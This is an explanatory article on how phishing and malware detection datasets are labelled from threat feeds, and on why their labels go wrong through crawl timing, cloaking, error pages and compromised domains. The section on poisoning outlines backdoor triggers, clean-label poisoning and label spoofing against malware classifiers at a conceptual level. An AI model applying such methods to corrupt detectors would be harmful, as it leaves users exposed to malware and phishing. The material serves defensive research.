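# Label noise and data poisoning in phishing and malware datasets built from threat-intelligence feeds

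## How does a threat feed become training data, and what makes a label wrong?

Phishing uses counterfeit messages or web pages to trick people into revealing passwords, card numbers and other private details. Malware is software that harms a machine or its user. Browsers, mail services and antivirus products try to stop both, and many now rely on machine-learning detectors, which are trained on many examples labelled malicious or benign and then classify new items. According to Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, satisfactory detection requires tens to hundreds of millions of labelled program files. That is too many to label by hand, so developers take some labels from threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of items that somebody has reported as malicious (web addresses, domains, IP addresses, or the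 hashes that identify files). Other labels come from the verdicts of antivirus products.

### From a first report to a labelled row

Suppose a bank's customer gets an email linking to a copy of the bank's login page and reports the link to PhishTank, a free community site that Cisco's Talos security group runs. Other registered users then open the page and vote on whether it is phishing. According to PhishTank's *FAQ*, the number of votes an address needs depends on the voters' history and is always more than one. PhishTank adds confirmed addresses to a file that anyone can download, which it refreshes every hour. Each row holds the address, the times of report and verification, the imitated brand if known, and a flag showing that the page is online, according to PhishTank's *Developer Information*. The file leaves out addresses that the voters rejected, so it supplies examples of only one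 class. It also leaves out the page's code, which most detectors need.

In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) fetched pages from addresses supplied by PhishTank, the Anti-Phishing Working Group (an industry body that pools its members' reports) and the security company Netcraft. Their crawler opened each address in a real Chrome browser within minutes of the report and saved what came back. They then removed duplicates and pages with titles such as "not found", grouped the remaining pages by similarity, and had a person review one representative of each group, largest groups first. The decision to keep or drop that page also applied to its nearest neighbours, so one to three hours of human work could serve a collection of some 617,000 pages. The benign pages came from the browsing records of Webroot security customers and from Google results for brands that phishers often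 imitate.

The crawler saved its copy of the page a little after the voters judged it, and from a different network address. The dataset row pairs the voters' verdict with the crawler's copy, so if the page changed in between, the row is wrong even though nobody made a mistake. Benign pages usually have no verdict and are labeled based on where their URLs came from. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, call this kind of reasoning a strong hypothesis, whether it assumes that everything on a blacklist is malicious or that everything in an app store is benign.

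Files take a different route, which can begin when an office worker uploads a suspicious attachment to VirusTotal. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service checks submissions with more than 70 antivirus scanners and address blocklists. VirusTotal is an aggregator, a service that collects verdicts from many sources and reports them together, and each vendor's scanner is called an engine. Anyone can submit a file, including attackers. The results go to the uploader and to the companies behind the engines, which use them to improve their products. VirusTotal began as an exchange in which users got scan reports and antivirus companies got new samples. It gives no verdict of its own, and its *Contributors* page directs complaints about false alarms to the company responsible for the engine.

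Most dataset builders turn the seventy verdicts into a label with a threshold rule, which counts a file as malicious when at least t engines flag it. If vⱼ(x) is 1 when engine j flags file x and 0 otherwise, the condition is v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + vₙ(x) ≥ t. The engines' makers decide each v, but the dataset's builder chooses t because no authority sets its value.

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) applied a careful version of the rule to 3.2 million files. They selected files on the day of their first submission to VirusTotal, fetched one report within 24 hours, and fetched another at least 90 days after submission. They labeled a file benign if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after submission, and malicious if it was flagged by five or more engines with no known ties to one another, such as shared ownership or licensed technology. They discarded the files in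 between. That probably makes the labels cleaner and the task easier, since the engines disagreed on the discarded files.

The waiting period gives antivirus labels time to settle, which may take 20 or 30 days after a new threat appears, according to research that Ceschin and colleagues cite. EMBER2024 includes 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that later passed the five-engine threshold. A builder who applied the same rule on the first day would have labeled them all benign.

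### What the detector learns from

A detector classifies an item by its features, which are its measurable properties. For phishing, these come mainly from the address (its length and short runs of characters) and the page's HTML code (its text, tags, links and structure). Facts about the hosting server can also help, but they take time to fetch, and a browser has only a few hundred milliseconds to classify a page. The usual models range from simple linear classifiers through small neural networks to large language models. Some detectors instead identify the brand a page imitates and check whether the address belongs to that brand. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) catalogues the datasets, which include plain lists of addresses, such as PhishTank and OpenPhish, collections of saved pages, such as Phishpedia, and collections of emails.

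For program files, most research in this field uses static analysis, which reads a file without running it, rather than dynamic analysis, which runs the file in an isolated virtual machine and records what it does. Static features include the file's size, header fields, text strings and digital signature details. EMBER2024 represents each file as 2,568 numbers. The standard model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and it is usually built with LightGBM. The common datasets are the EMBER series and SOREL-20M for Windows programs, Drebin for Android apps and Contagio for PDF files. Many such datasets contain features and labels but not the files. Joyce and colleagues could not release the files for EMBER2024, so a user who doubts a label has to get the original from VirusTotal.

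### Label noise

Label noise means labels that are wrong without anyone having intended it. With two classes there are two ways to be wrong:

| | Recorded as malicious | Recorded as benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly malicious** | Correct: a live phishing page that voters confirmed | Wrong: new malware that no engine flags yet |
| **Truly benign** | Wrong: a host's "page removed" notice, saved under a reported phishing address | Correct: an ordinary program that no engine flags |

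The harm from wrong labels depends on where the errors fall. Under uniform noise, every item has the same chance of a wrong label. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) gives random slips by crowd workers as the typical case. The closest equivalent in security would be a PhishTank voter pressing the wrong button, though the other votes could override the mistake. Under class-dependent noise, the chance differs between malicious and benign items but is the same within each class. A high threshold, such as 20 flags, pushes labels toward this pattern because very few harmless programs reach it, while a fair amount of real malware falls short and is recorded as benign.

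Under feature-dependent noise the chance also varies with the item's own properties. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating emergent malware label noise in DNN-based Android malware detection*, describe new variants of Android malware that VirusTotal's engines overlook, so that the wrong labels collect on the newest threats. Something similar happens with phishing pages on a compromised host, a legitimate site that an attacker has broken into. Dalton and colleagues note that the site's owner or hosting provider often removes such pages before a crawler arrives. (The general literature has other names for the same three types. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) they are symmetric, asymmetric and instance-dependent noise; elsewhere they are noise completely at random, at random and not at random.)

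A little algebra shows why uniform noise is the mildest. Say a detector is truly wrong on a share R of items, and the noise reverses each label with probability η, below one half. The detector disagrees with the recorded label when it is wrong and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label is reversed. The rate of disagreement is therefore

(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

With η at 10%, a detector with a true error of 2% appears to err on 11.6% of items, and one with a true error of 5% appears to err on 14%. Both error rates are inflated, but the better detector still has the lower one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that, because this order is preserved, a learner with enough data can pick the hypothesis with the fewest apparent errors and still do well. The argument no longer holds when η varies from item to item. For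 example, if the newest malware is mislabeled as benign, training rewards a detector that also classifies it as benign.

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) reports the effect in an experiment on small pictures of clothing. With 35% of the labels wrong, a neural network scored 89% on a clean test set under uniform noise and 76% under feature-dependent noise. The order reversed on held-out data with the same kind of noise, where the scores were 58% under uniform noise and 83% under feature-dependent noise. Anyone who had only the noisy labels to check against would have thought the worse model was better. Going from a tenth of the training set to all of it raised accuracy from 82% to 89% under uniform noise but left it at about 76% under feature-dependent noise. The mechanism does not depend on the pictures, though the size of the gap may be different for malware.

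### Poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of examples in training data so that the trained model errs as the attacker wishes. Diochnos distinguishes it from noise because a poisoner chooses which examples to tamper with, within a budget fixed beforehand, whereas noise affects examples by chance and has no budget. Cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to scanners and the phishing page to intended victims, is a borderline case. The phisher deceives the crawler on purpose, which can produce a wrong label, but does so to keep the page online. The wrong label therefore counts as label noise unless someone is targeting the training set.

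NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by goal in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An availability attack makes the detector worse overall, until its owner can no longer use it. A targeted attack changes the verdict on a few items chosen in advance, such as one company's app, without affecting general performance. A backdoor attack trains the model to react to a trigger, a pattern the attacker later adds to malware so that it evades detection. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), only backdoor attacks require the attacker to alter items at the time of use as well as during training. Two numbers describe an attack's strength. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker supplied, and the attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the poisoned model misclassifies as intended.

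Attacks also differ in their means.

| Means | What the attacker changes | Who assigns the label | Is the label correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label poisoning | The file or page | The normal labelling process | Yes |
| Label-flipping | The label | The attacker | No |
| Label spoofing | The file | The engines, misled by the change | No |

The labelling process limits which kinds of poisoning an attacker can use. Severi and colleagues argue that malware authors cannot flip labels because they do not control the pool of independent engines that assigns them, which leaves clean-label poisoning. NIST uses malware as its example of the clean-label setting for the same reason. Where people vote on labels, as at PhishTank, an attacker could conceivably flip them. PhishTank ties every report and vote to a registered account so that the community can judge each member's record.

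*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) introduced label spoofing as a third route. The attacker alters a harmless program so that the engines detect something malicious in it, without changing the label directly. The program still does nothing harmful when it runs, so whether its label is wrong depends on whether a label should describe what a file contains or what it does. Behaviour seems the better standard for a detector meant to protect users, and by that standard the label is wrong.

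### Measuring a detector

Detector evaluations use four quantities. Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. The base rate is the share of all examined items that are malicious.

In a test set of 10,000 web pages with a 1% base rate, 100 pages are phishing and 9,900 are benign. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the phishing pages and 99 of the benign ones. Its precision is 90 out of 189, or 48%, so more than half of its alarms are false. If 46% of the 10,000 pages were phishing instead, the same detector would flag 4,140 phishing pages and 54 benign ones, and its precision would be 99%.

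Phishing makes up 46% of the PhreshPhish test set, and Dalton and colleagues found similarly high base rates in other public datasets. They built benchmarks with base rates from 0.05% to 5% to imitate real use. With recall held at 90%, the precision of their best model fell from 97% at a base rate of 24% to 9% at a base rate of 0.05%. Results on file datasets can be misread in the same way. The EMBER2024 detector catches 94.48% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, but its test set is half malware by design. If one file in a hundred were malicious, its precision at those rates would be about 49%.

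All of these counts depend on the test labels being correct. When a detector flags a phishing page labelled benign, the evaluation counts a false positive. If 20 of the 99 false alarms in the example were mislabelled phishing pages, the real precision would be 58%, not the published 48%.

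## Why do phishing datasets contain so many pages that are not phishing pages?

A report in a phishing feed describes what was at one address at one time. Suppose PhishTank's voters confirm a fake bank login page at noon, the hosting company removes it at two o'clock, and a research crawler opens the address at six. The dataset then contains a removal notice labelled "phishing". How often this kind of mislabelling happens depends on how long phishing pages stay online and on what a crawler receives after the page is removed or while the phisher is hiding it.

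### How long a phishing page lasts

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with a large financial company to find visits to phishing sites in the company's logs. A copied login page often loads its logo, fonts or scripts from the real company's servers, and some phishing sites forward their victims to the real site afterwards. In both cases, the company's logs record the visit and the address of the phishing page. The researchers collected these log entries for 404,628 phishing addresses between October 2018 and September 2019. They kept entries from the week before and the week after a site appeared in a feed, and separated human visitors from crawlers. About 4.8 million entries came from visitors the company could link to a customer account. The paper's abstract calls these 4.8 million victims, but they are visits, and one person could make several.

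Oest and colleagues based their timeline only on visitors whose accounts criminals later accessed or used for fraud. On average, the first of these victims visited a phishing page 8 hours and 44 minutes before its address appeared in a feed, and the last visited 12 hours and 26 minutes after, a span of about 21 hours. 63% of the victims had already visited by the time of the listing, which is when a dataset builder who relies on feeds first learns of the page.

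The 21 hours cover the period of visits in a single attack. The page itself can stay online longer, with few visitors once browsers start to show warnings. When Oest and colleagues grouped the pages by domain, the average campaign lasted 13.55 days and the one with the most victims lasted 259 days, because phishers kept putting new pages on domains they already had. A domain can therefore keep responding long after the reported page is gone.

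Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, object that the earlier sample covered only phishing sites that contacted the servers of a single brand, which they identify as PayPal. To measure the pages directly, they ran a crawler from April to September 2024 that took 286,237 addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's feed and reopened each one every 30 minutes until it failed three times in a row. The median page lasted 5.46 hours after it was listed. The mean was 54 hours, because a minority of pages survived for weeks.

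Kaspersky, a security company, found longer lifetimes in an older and much smaller sample. According to Dark Reading's *One-Third of Phishing Pages Active Less Than a Day*, it followed 5,307 pages in the summer of 2021 and found that a quarter were inactive within 13 hours and half within 94. A different mix of pages could explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues' method can also err in both directions. It may count a removed site as live if the server sends the removal notice as an ordinary page, and it counts a live site as dead if the site starts refusing the crawler. They found that 3.2% of the addresses came back after three failures in a row, so the second error does occur.

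If the 5.46-hour figure is roughly right, a crawler that processes a feed once a night will miss most of the phishing pages. The loss also varies by the brand being imitated. Fake US Postal Service pages had a median life of 1.76 hours, compared with 8.68 hours for fake Facebook pages. Two hours after listing, more than half of the postal pages are gone, while more than half of the Facebook pages are still up. Crawling at that point produces feature-dependent noise, with the wrong labels concentrated on parcel scams.

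Lee and colleagues also recorded how the pages went offline, for some 90,000 domains that imitated the ten most common targets. In 67% of cases the domain name stopped leading to any server, in 27% the server responded that the page did not exist, and in 5% it took too long to respond. The "not found" responses are less common than the dead domain names but probably worse for a dataset. A dead domain name usually gives the crawler nothing to save, whereas a "not found" page is ordinary HTML that a crawler will store if it doesn't check for errors.

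### What the crawler saves instead

Takedown notices and error pages are the most obvious non-phishing pages in these datasets. The host replaces the phishing page with a standard banner, or the server returns a code such as 404 (not found), 403 (forbidden) or 500 (server fault) with a short text. Thousands of these pages are nearly identical, so a filter can find them easily. But they do not always mean that the phishing has stopped. Oest and colleagues found several phishing sites that showed a false "domain suspended" notice to suspected investigators. A dataset builder who discards such an address as dead loses a live phishing site that is better defended than most.

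Those false notices are a form of cloaking. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of malicious-address detection, distinguishes two types. In server-side cloaking, the server selects what to send based on details of the request, such as the network address it came from. In client-side cloaking, the server sends the page, but the page first checks whether a person is there, for example with a pop-up that the visitor has to answer.

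Most phishing kits, the ready-made packages from which phishers set up their sites, include some cloaking. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites a count of 2,831 kits out of 2,933, or 96.5%. These kits are able to cloak, but a given crawler could get the wrong page on a far smaller share of visits. The paper's own experiment gives a better idea of that share. Over 21 days, it compared a standard crawler, running from a US cloud service, with one that adapted its apparent location and browser settings to each suspicious address. The adaptive crawler raised the detection rates of three phishing detectors by up to 33.8%. The usual gain was presumably smaller, but a standard crawler evidently misses a good deal.

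Some phishing sites redirect unwanted visitors, such as crawlers, to the genuine website of the company they imitate. The dataset then contains a real bank's home page labeled "phishing". This seems to be the most harmful kind of error, because it trains the detector to block the page it should protect, and a filter that looks for error messages will not catch it. Dalton and colleagues, who built the PhreshPhish dataset, found such redirects in their own crawls and warn that cloaking errors can poison a model.

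Phishing sites also block visitors by region. A phisher targeting customers of a Japanese bank may send visitors from Virginia an error or an unrelated page. A collection crawled from one country will therefore contain too little phishing aimed at other countries, and some of the pages it records as phishing will be these error or unrelated pages. Nakano and colleagues used 91 different combinations of settings for the sites in their trial. A crawler in the right country may still miss the phishing page, because some campaigns give each visitor a personal address. Eight of the twenty largest campaigns that Oest and colleagues examined did this, so the link that a victim reported could fail for everyone else.

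A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, stops the crawler from reaching the page behind it, so the crawler saves the puzzle page instead. According to Dalton and colleagues, legitimate sites are still the main users of CAPTCHAs, but phishers have adopted them too. The puzzle page looks much the same whether the site behind it is phishing or legitimate. Its label may well be correct for the site, but a model can't learn anything about phishing from the saved page.

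Some pages load fully only in a real browser. Many modern sites send a nearly empty file with a script that builds the visible page, and a simple crawler saves the file without running the script. Oest and colleagues also found phishing kits whose first page contained only a redirect to the next. In these cases the phishing site is live and the label is right, but the stored HTML does not contain the phishing page. Benign pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, have the same problem because its crawler does not run scripts either.

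Dataset builders sometimes try to avoid collecting non-phishing pages by checking that the address is active. *CompPhish* (Goenka, 2026) describes a dataset of 7,204 phishing and 8,154 legitimate pages whose code was saved "while it is active". This guards against pages that have disappeared but helps little against cloaking, because a cloaked site is also active and returns different content to the crawler.

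### Why models trained on addresses suffer less

The address in a dataset row is the string that somebody reported. It doesn't change when the host removes the page, and it is the same for a crawler as for a victim in another country. A detector that learns only from addresses can use the voters' verdict without revisiting the page, so none of the failures above can spoil its training examples.

Aljofey, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *An effective detection approach for phishing websites using URL and HTML features*, list among the limitations of their earlier URL-only detector that it did not check whether a page was live or returned an error. That is a fair criticism of a detector in use, but ignoring the page's status is an advantage for the quality of training labels. Their 2022 detector also uses the page's text and links, so anything that goes wrong in a crawl can affect it.

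The drawback of this protection is that addresses carry less evidence than pages. In Oest and colleagues' data, 29% of phishing addresses contained nothing deceptive, and another 35% had misleading words only in the part after an innocent-looking domain. Some label noise also remains. Of the phishing emails that the same study matched to a phishing site, only 4% contained the address of the final page. The rest used links that forwarded the victim, sometimes through several steps. Someone who reports the link in an email is therefore often reporting a forwarding address, while the "phishing" label describes the page it led to that day.

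### The PhreshPhish audit

The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* notes that public phishing datasets often contain dead, duplicate or incomplete links. Dalton and colleagues quantified the problem. Although they crawled links promptly, using machines with varied network addresses and browser identities, they still collected many unusable pages, so they cleaned their dataset, PhreshPhish, in two stages.

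The first stage automatically removes repeated addresses, rows without HTML, and pages whose titles contain one of about fifteen keywords, such as "404", "forbidden", "suspended", "denied" or "just a moment" (the title of a common waiting page). In the second stage, Dalton and colleagues manually review representative pages, once with the pages grouped by text and once by title.

They then ran the same procedure on two public datasets that contain both addresses and HTML, Crawling2024 and the one Aljofey and colleagues built for their 2022 detector. In the first version of the audit, the reviewer looked at 60 text groups and 50 titles per dataset. Dalton and colleagues released PhreshPhish in May 2025 and enlarged it in February 2026 with pages collected up to December 2025. The revised paper repeats the audit on the enlarged dataset, but its figures for the other two are unchanged.

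| | Aljofey | Crawling2024 | PhreshPhish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages before cleaning | 27,280 | 26,687 | 250,002 |
| Phishing pages rejected | 17,882 (65.5%) | 11,694 (43.8%) | 2,418 (0.97%) |
| Benign pages before cleaning | 32,972 | 29,428 | 366,991 |
| Benign pages rejected | 11,726 (35.6%) | 4,285 (14.6%) | 790 (0.2%) |

(The paper prints the last percentage as 0.02%, but 790 out of 366,991 is 0.2%.)

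It would be easy to read the first column as "65.5% of the phishing labels are wrong", and that is too strong. The reasons for removal in the Aljofey phishing class were these:

| Reason for removal | Phishing pages |
|---|---|
| Repeated address | 2,936 |
| No HTML saved | 1,843 |
| Error keyword in the title | 12,715 |
| Rejected by the reviewer, grouped by text | 2,530 |
| Rejected by the reviewer, grouped by title | 794 |
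| Total removed, as the paper gives it | 17,882 |

Three of the rows hold pages with the wrong content, and they total 16,039 pages, or 58.8% of the class. Repeated addresses and entries without HTML are not label errors, because the repeats are labeled correctly and the entries without HTML are missing data.

That figure may be too high, because the same page can appear in more than one row. The last four reasons add up to 17,882, so the total does not count the 2,936 repeats separately. Some or all of them may be among the error pages. If all of them are, and each address should count only once, the number of wrong pages falls to 13,103, or 48.0% of the class. The share of the phishing class that was not phishing content is therefore between about 48% and 59%. The same calculation for Crawling2024 gives 34% to 38%.

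These ranges depend on the filter's decisions being correct, and a few of those decisions were probably wrong. One of the keywords is "found", so if the filter matches parts of words, it will also reject the home pages of charitable foundations. Such mistakes could matter for the benign class, but they probably don't account for many of the 12,715 error titles among the phishing pages.

Dalton and colleagues also estimate that 3,242 pages would be left in the Aljofey phishing class if a reviewer went through all of it. They assume that the 9,398 pages that survived would be rejected at the same 65.5% rate as before. This seems too pessimistic, because most of that rate comes from the title filter, which had already been applied to every page and would reject no more. The manual stage rejected 3,324 of the 12,722 pages that reached it, or 26%, and applying that rate to the survivors would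 leave about 6,900. Even 26% may be too high, since the reviewer began with the largest groups, where copies of the same notice are most common.

The low rejection rate for PhreshPhish calls for a different caution, because Dalton and colleagues judged their dataset by the method they had used to build it. The automatic stage found nothing because it had already removed everything it could recognise, and the manual stage repeated the same kind of review. A rate under 1% is good evidence that mass-produced error pages are now rare in the collection, but much weaker evidence about cloaked pages that look like ordinary websites. If a phishing site sent the crawler to a small shop's home page, that page would resemble few others, fall into a small group and probably never come before the reviewer. Dalton and colleagues claim only that the dataset has fewer errors than the others under the same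 procedure. A person reading a random sample page by page would provide a more independent check.

Dalton and colleagues acknowledge that the phishing pages they captured may be easier to capture, and so easier to detect, than the ones they missed. Cleaning doesn't help with this. When a cloaked site returns an error page, the filter correctly removes the page, and the dataset loses its only trace of a sophisticated phishing site. The remaining labels are more accurate, but the dataset leans towards less sophisticated phishing.

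### How "404 Not Found" comes to mean phishing

Phishing pages often disappear before a crawler reaches them, while benign sites tend to stay up. The crawler then saves an error page under the phishing label, and a model can learn to associate error messages with phishing. In the Aljofey dataset, 17,733 pages had an error keyword in the title, and 72% of these (12,715) were labeled "phishing", compared with 45% of all pages in the dataset. In Crawling2024, the figures were 90% and 48%.

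A learner picks up a clue when it is more common in one class than in the other. Error titles appeared on 46.6% of the Aljofey phishing pages and 15.2% of the benign ones, which makes them about three times as common among phishing. Multiplying that ratio by the ratio of the class sizes gives the odds that a page with an error title carries the phishing label:

(0.466 / 0.152) × (27,280 / 32,972) ≈ 2.5 to 1,

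which is the 72% again. In Crawling2024 error titles were more than ten times as common among phishing pages. There, a program that did nothing except look for these keywords would catch 24% of the "phishing" pages and wrongly flag 2% of the benign ones. Nine out of ten of its alarms would count as correct, and hardly any of them would involve an actual phishing page.

Aljofey and colleagues' detector could have learned to treat the text of an error page as a sign of phishing. Its inputs included short runs of characters from the page's text and HTML, weighted by how often they occur in the page and how rare they are elsewhere. The classifier was XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree splits the pages by whether some input is above a certain value, and training favours splits that separate the labels well. A split on the characters of "not found" would separate them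 rather well. Test pages from the same collection contain the same error pages, so the shortcut would raise the test score too.

Aljofey and colleagues report 96.76% accuracy on this dataset, with 1.39% of benign pages wrongly flagged. About 15% of the benign pages had error titles, so a detector that treated every error page as phishing would have wrongly flagged at least that share of them. If the test pages resembled the rest, their detector flagged at most one in eleven of the benign error pages. It must have had some way to tell these from the error pages labelled as phishing, perhaps by the address or by the wording of particular hosting companies' notices. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the 96.76% depends on error pages, but we could find out by training and testing the same detector on the cleaned pages.

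A detector trained on error pages labelled as phishing learns a rule that doesn't help it catch working phishing sites, because those show victims a login form. The rule applies only when someone follows a dead link, and if the missing page belonged to a real shop, the customer gets a false phishing warning.

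## How should a hacked legitimate site be labelled?

A dataset builder who saves the right page at the right moment still has to decide what the label covers. When an attacker breaks into a shop's website and adds a fake bank login page, that page is phishing, but the domain still belongs to an honest owner and its other pages still sell goods. The fake page's address also becomes harmless once the owner deletes the page. Whether "malicious" or "benign" is correct therefore depends on which part of the site the label describes and when.

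*COMAR* (Maroofi, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) sorts active domains into benign, malicious and compromised, where "malicious" means that an attacker registered the domain in order to abuse it. The distinction matters because the registry that runs an ending such as .fr can switch off an attacker's domain without harming anybody else, but if it switches off a hacked shop's domain, the shop loses its website and email, as Interisle's *Research Methodology* explains. For a hacked site, the owner or hosting company should instead remove the attacker's page and secure the site.

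### One hacked shop, labelled at three levels

Suppose a garden shop has 400 pages on a shared server, where 250 other small businesses have 40 pages each. An attacker gets in through outdated software and adds one phishing page. While that page is online, the builder could attach the label "malicious" at any of these levels:

| What the builder labels malicious | Legitimate pages mislabelled |
|---|---|
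| The full address of the phishing page | None |
| The shop's domain | The shop's 400 pages |
| The server's IP address | The shop's 400 pages and its neighbours' 10,000 |

Labelling the domain benign would be right for 400 of the shop's 401 pages but would mislabel the phishing page. After the clean-up, the page-level label is out of date too, though it affects only one URL, which no longer works.

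Far more than 10,000 sites can share one IP address. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) collected 1.52 million domains that at least five VirusTotal engines had flagged and that VirusTotal first saw between January and May 2026. Two IP addresses each served more than 230,000 of the domains that the study attributed to attackers. Both addresses belong to Cloudflare, which relays traffic between visitors and its customers' servers. Unrelated customers can share an address, so a label on one of these addresses is almost no evidence about any one site behind it.

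Domain-level errors are also likely to be feature-dependent noise, because hacked sites tend to be older, with ordinary business content and a lot of third-party software. A detector that uses domain age as a feature and is trained on these mislabelled rows will underestimate how strongly an old domain indicates a legitimate site.

### Free hosting platforms

Site-building services such as Weebly pose the same labelling problem as hacked sites, although the attacker hasn't hacked the platform. Each customer gets a subdomain, a name in front of the company's own domain. Phishers therefore share weebly.com with legitimate customers such as florists and sports clubs, and a single label for the whole domain is wrong for one group or the other. Certificates don't help much, since sites on these platforms often share them, as Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta (2026) observe in *Phishing in the Noise*.

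De Silva, Nabeel and colleagues (2021), in *Compromised or Attacker-Owned*, studied more than 800 million VirusTotal scans of web addresses from August to November 2019 and trained models to recognise shared platforms. These platforms made up less than 1% of the domains with malicious websites but held 46.5% of the malicious pages, so their share of a dataset depends heavily on whether it counts domains or pages.

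For platforms, De Silva and colleagues recommend blocking the subdomain. The subdomain is usually the right level for a label too, because one customer controls everything under it. However, they classified 19.5% of the malicious sites on platforms as compromised, so the customer may be a victim, in which case only a page-level label is safe.

Strutt and Piscitello (2026) write in *Phishing Landscape 2026* that phishers choose platforms partly because companies trust the base domains, such as pages.dev and windows.net. Their firm, Interisle, compiles yearly phishing statistics from several feeds. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026), which carries Interisle's figures, lists 432,990 attacks through subdomain providers in the year to April 2026, up from 202,585 the year before. Total phishing attacks also more than doubled, so the platforms' share stayed at about 10%.

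### How long the label stays true

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Indicator of Benignity*, studied complaints that domains had been wrongly blocked by a large security vendor, whose verdicts feed the firewalls of more than 65,000 organisations. Customers submitted 123,491 of these complaints between 2019 and 2024, and the vendor accepted 98% of them. Most of the complaints about the vendor's own detectors concerned its malicious-website detectors, and most of the domains in those complaints belonged to small businesses. Many of these sites were hacked when the detector flagged them but clean by the time somebody complained. The vendor recorded them as false positives, although the original verdicts had been correct.

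The median complaint came 120 days after detection, so a label without a date can be wrong for months before anyone objects. Using accepted complaints to correct an old dataset can also introduce errors, since a complaint made in June doesn't show that the site was harmless in February.

Liu and colleagues then built a tool that uses a language model to search the web for trustworthy evidence that a flagged domain has a legitimate owner. Over two months, it found such evidence for 6,571 of about 15 million flagged domains. The vendor's researchers agreed that 4,338 of these were false positives. Another 2,051, nearly a third, had legitimate owners but real malicious activity, and the researchers could not have recorded both facts with only two labels.

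A benign label can also become outdated when an owner lets a domain lapse, because an attacker can then register it and inherit its good reputation. Maroofi and colleagues found seven domains in their sample that attackers seemed to have acquired this way. An archived copy from before the new registration would accurately show the previous owner's honest business.

A sensible dataset row would label the exact page, give the time of the check, and record separately whether the domain is the attacker's own, a compromised host or a platform. This fits De Silva and colleagues' advice that attackers' own domains can stay blocked permanently, but compromised ones only temporarily. The domain field is hard to fill in because feeds rarely include who registered the domain.

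### COMAR

COMAR is a classifier that takes a domain already on a blocklist and estimates whether an attacker registered it or hacked it. To get training examples, Maroofi and colleagues collected 41,002 working addresses between March and July 2019 from three phishing feeds and URLhaus, a feed of malware download sites. They left out free subdomain services and link shorteners, and labelled a subset by hand.

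The labellers visited each domain's home page and judged whether it belonged to a real site. Some cases were easy, such as a misspelling of PayPal with no home page and a single fake login page. Others were harder. One financial company's domain showed only a database error, which could have been damage from a hack or a placeholder left by a phisher. The labellers checked every domain again ten days later, assuming an honest webmaster would have noticed a hack by then. If the home page had been repaired, they counted the domain as compromised, as they did with the financial company's.

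This gave 1,321 phishing domains, of which 42% were compromised, and 1,008 malware domains, of which 57% were compromised. The classifier uses 38 features:

| Kind of feature | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the address | 9 | Brand names, words such as "account", hyphens |
| Home page content | 9 | Length, working internal links, web technologies used |
| Past DNS lookups | 6 | Date of the first lookup, number of mail-server lookups |
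| Popularity | 6 | Search results, archived copies, traffic rankings |
| Registration, certificate and current DNS settings | 8 | Domain age, price of the domain ending, valid certificate |

The strongest signs of a compromised domain were many internal links, many web technologies, a long home page and many search results. Most phishers don't do the work of building a real website. Without the home page features, the error rose to as much as 16% on phishing domains and 30% on malware domains.

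Maroofi and colleagues report 97% accuracy with 2.5% false positives, where a false positive is an attacker's domain classified as compromised. The opposite error, classifying a compromised domain as an attacker's, would get an innocent shop blocked. Based on their recall figures for phishing, this happens to 3% to 5% of compromised domains, depending on the model.

The 97% also measures agreement with people who judged the domains largely by their home pages, which supply the classifier's best features. Some of that agreement therefore comes from relying on the same evidence. The method is weakest when the home page is missing or damaged. In one case, hackers had replaced a legitimate site's home page with a row of d's, and COMAR classed the domain as malicious. Still, COMAR did much better than the 85% reached on the same phishing domains by a simple rule that classed a domain as malicious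 if it was under three months old or contained a brand name.

Domain age is a poor guide to whether a site was hacked or registered by an attacker, partly because attackers also hack new sites. Maroofi and colleagues gathered 18,810 hacked domains from hacker groups' social media accounts and forums. About 12% had been hacked within three months of registration, and about 32% within a year.

### When does the clock start?

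Lim, Sommese and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, applied simpler rules to a much larger collection of 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024. After removing about a thousand popular domains, they counted a domain as maliciously registered if it met any of four conditions: a brand name in the domain or subdomain, a close misspelling of one, a name with no English words, or registration in bulk with similar names. They classified 66.1% as maliciously registered and the rest as compromised.

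The median maliciously registered domain reached a blocklist 16.3 days after registration, and the median compromised domain 86 days after. Lim and colleagues conclude that blocklists are only slightly better at catching attackers' own domains than compromised ones, but the delay for a compromised domain includes the time before it was hacked. If a bakery registers its domain in 2015, a phisher hacks it on a Monday in 2024 and a feed lists it on Tuesday, the delay counts as nine years, even though the feed listed it within a day of the hack.

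For an attacker's domain, registration is at least the first step of the attack, although some attackers wait months before using the domain. For a compromised domain, the time from registration to detection mostly reflects how long the business had existed before the hack. The comparison therefore makes the feeds look slower on compromised domains than they are, and it can't show which kind they catch sooner. A fair test would measure both times from when the phishing page goes online.

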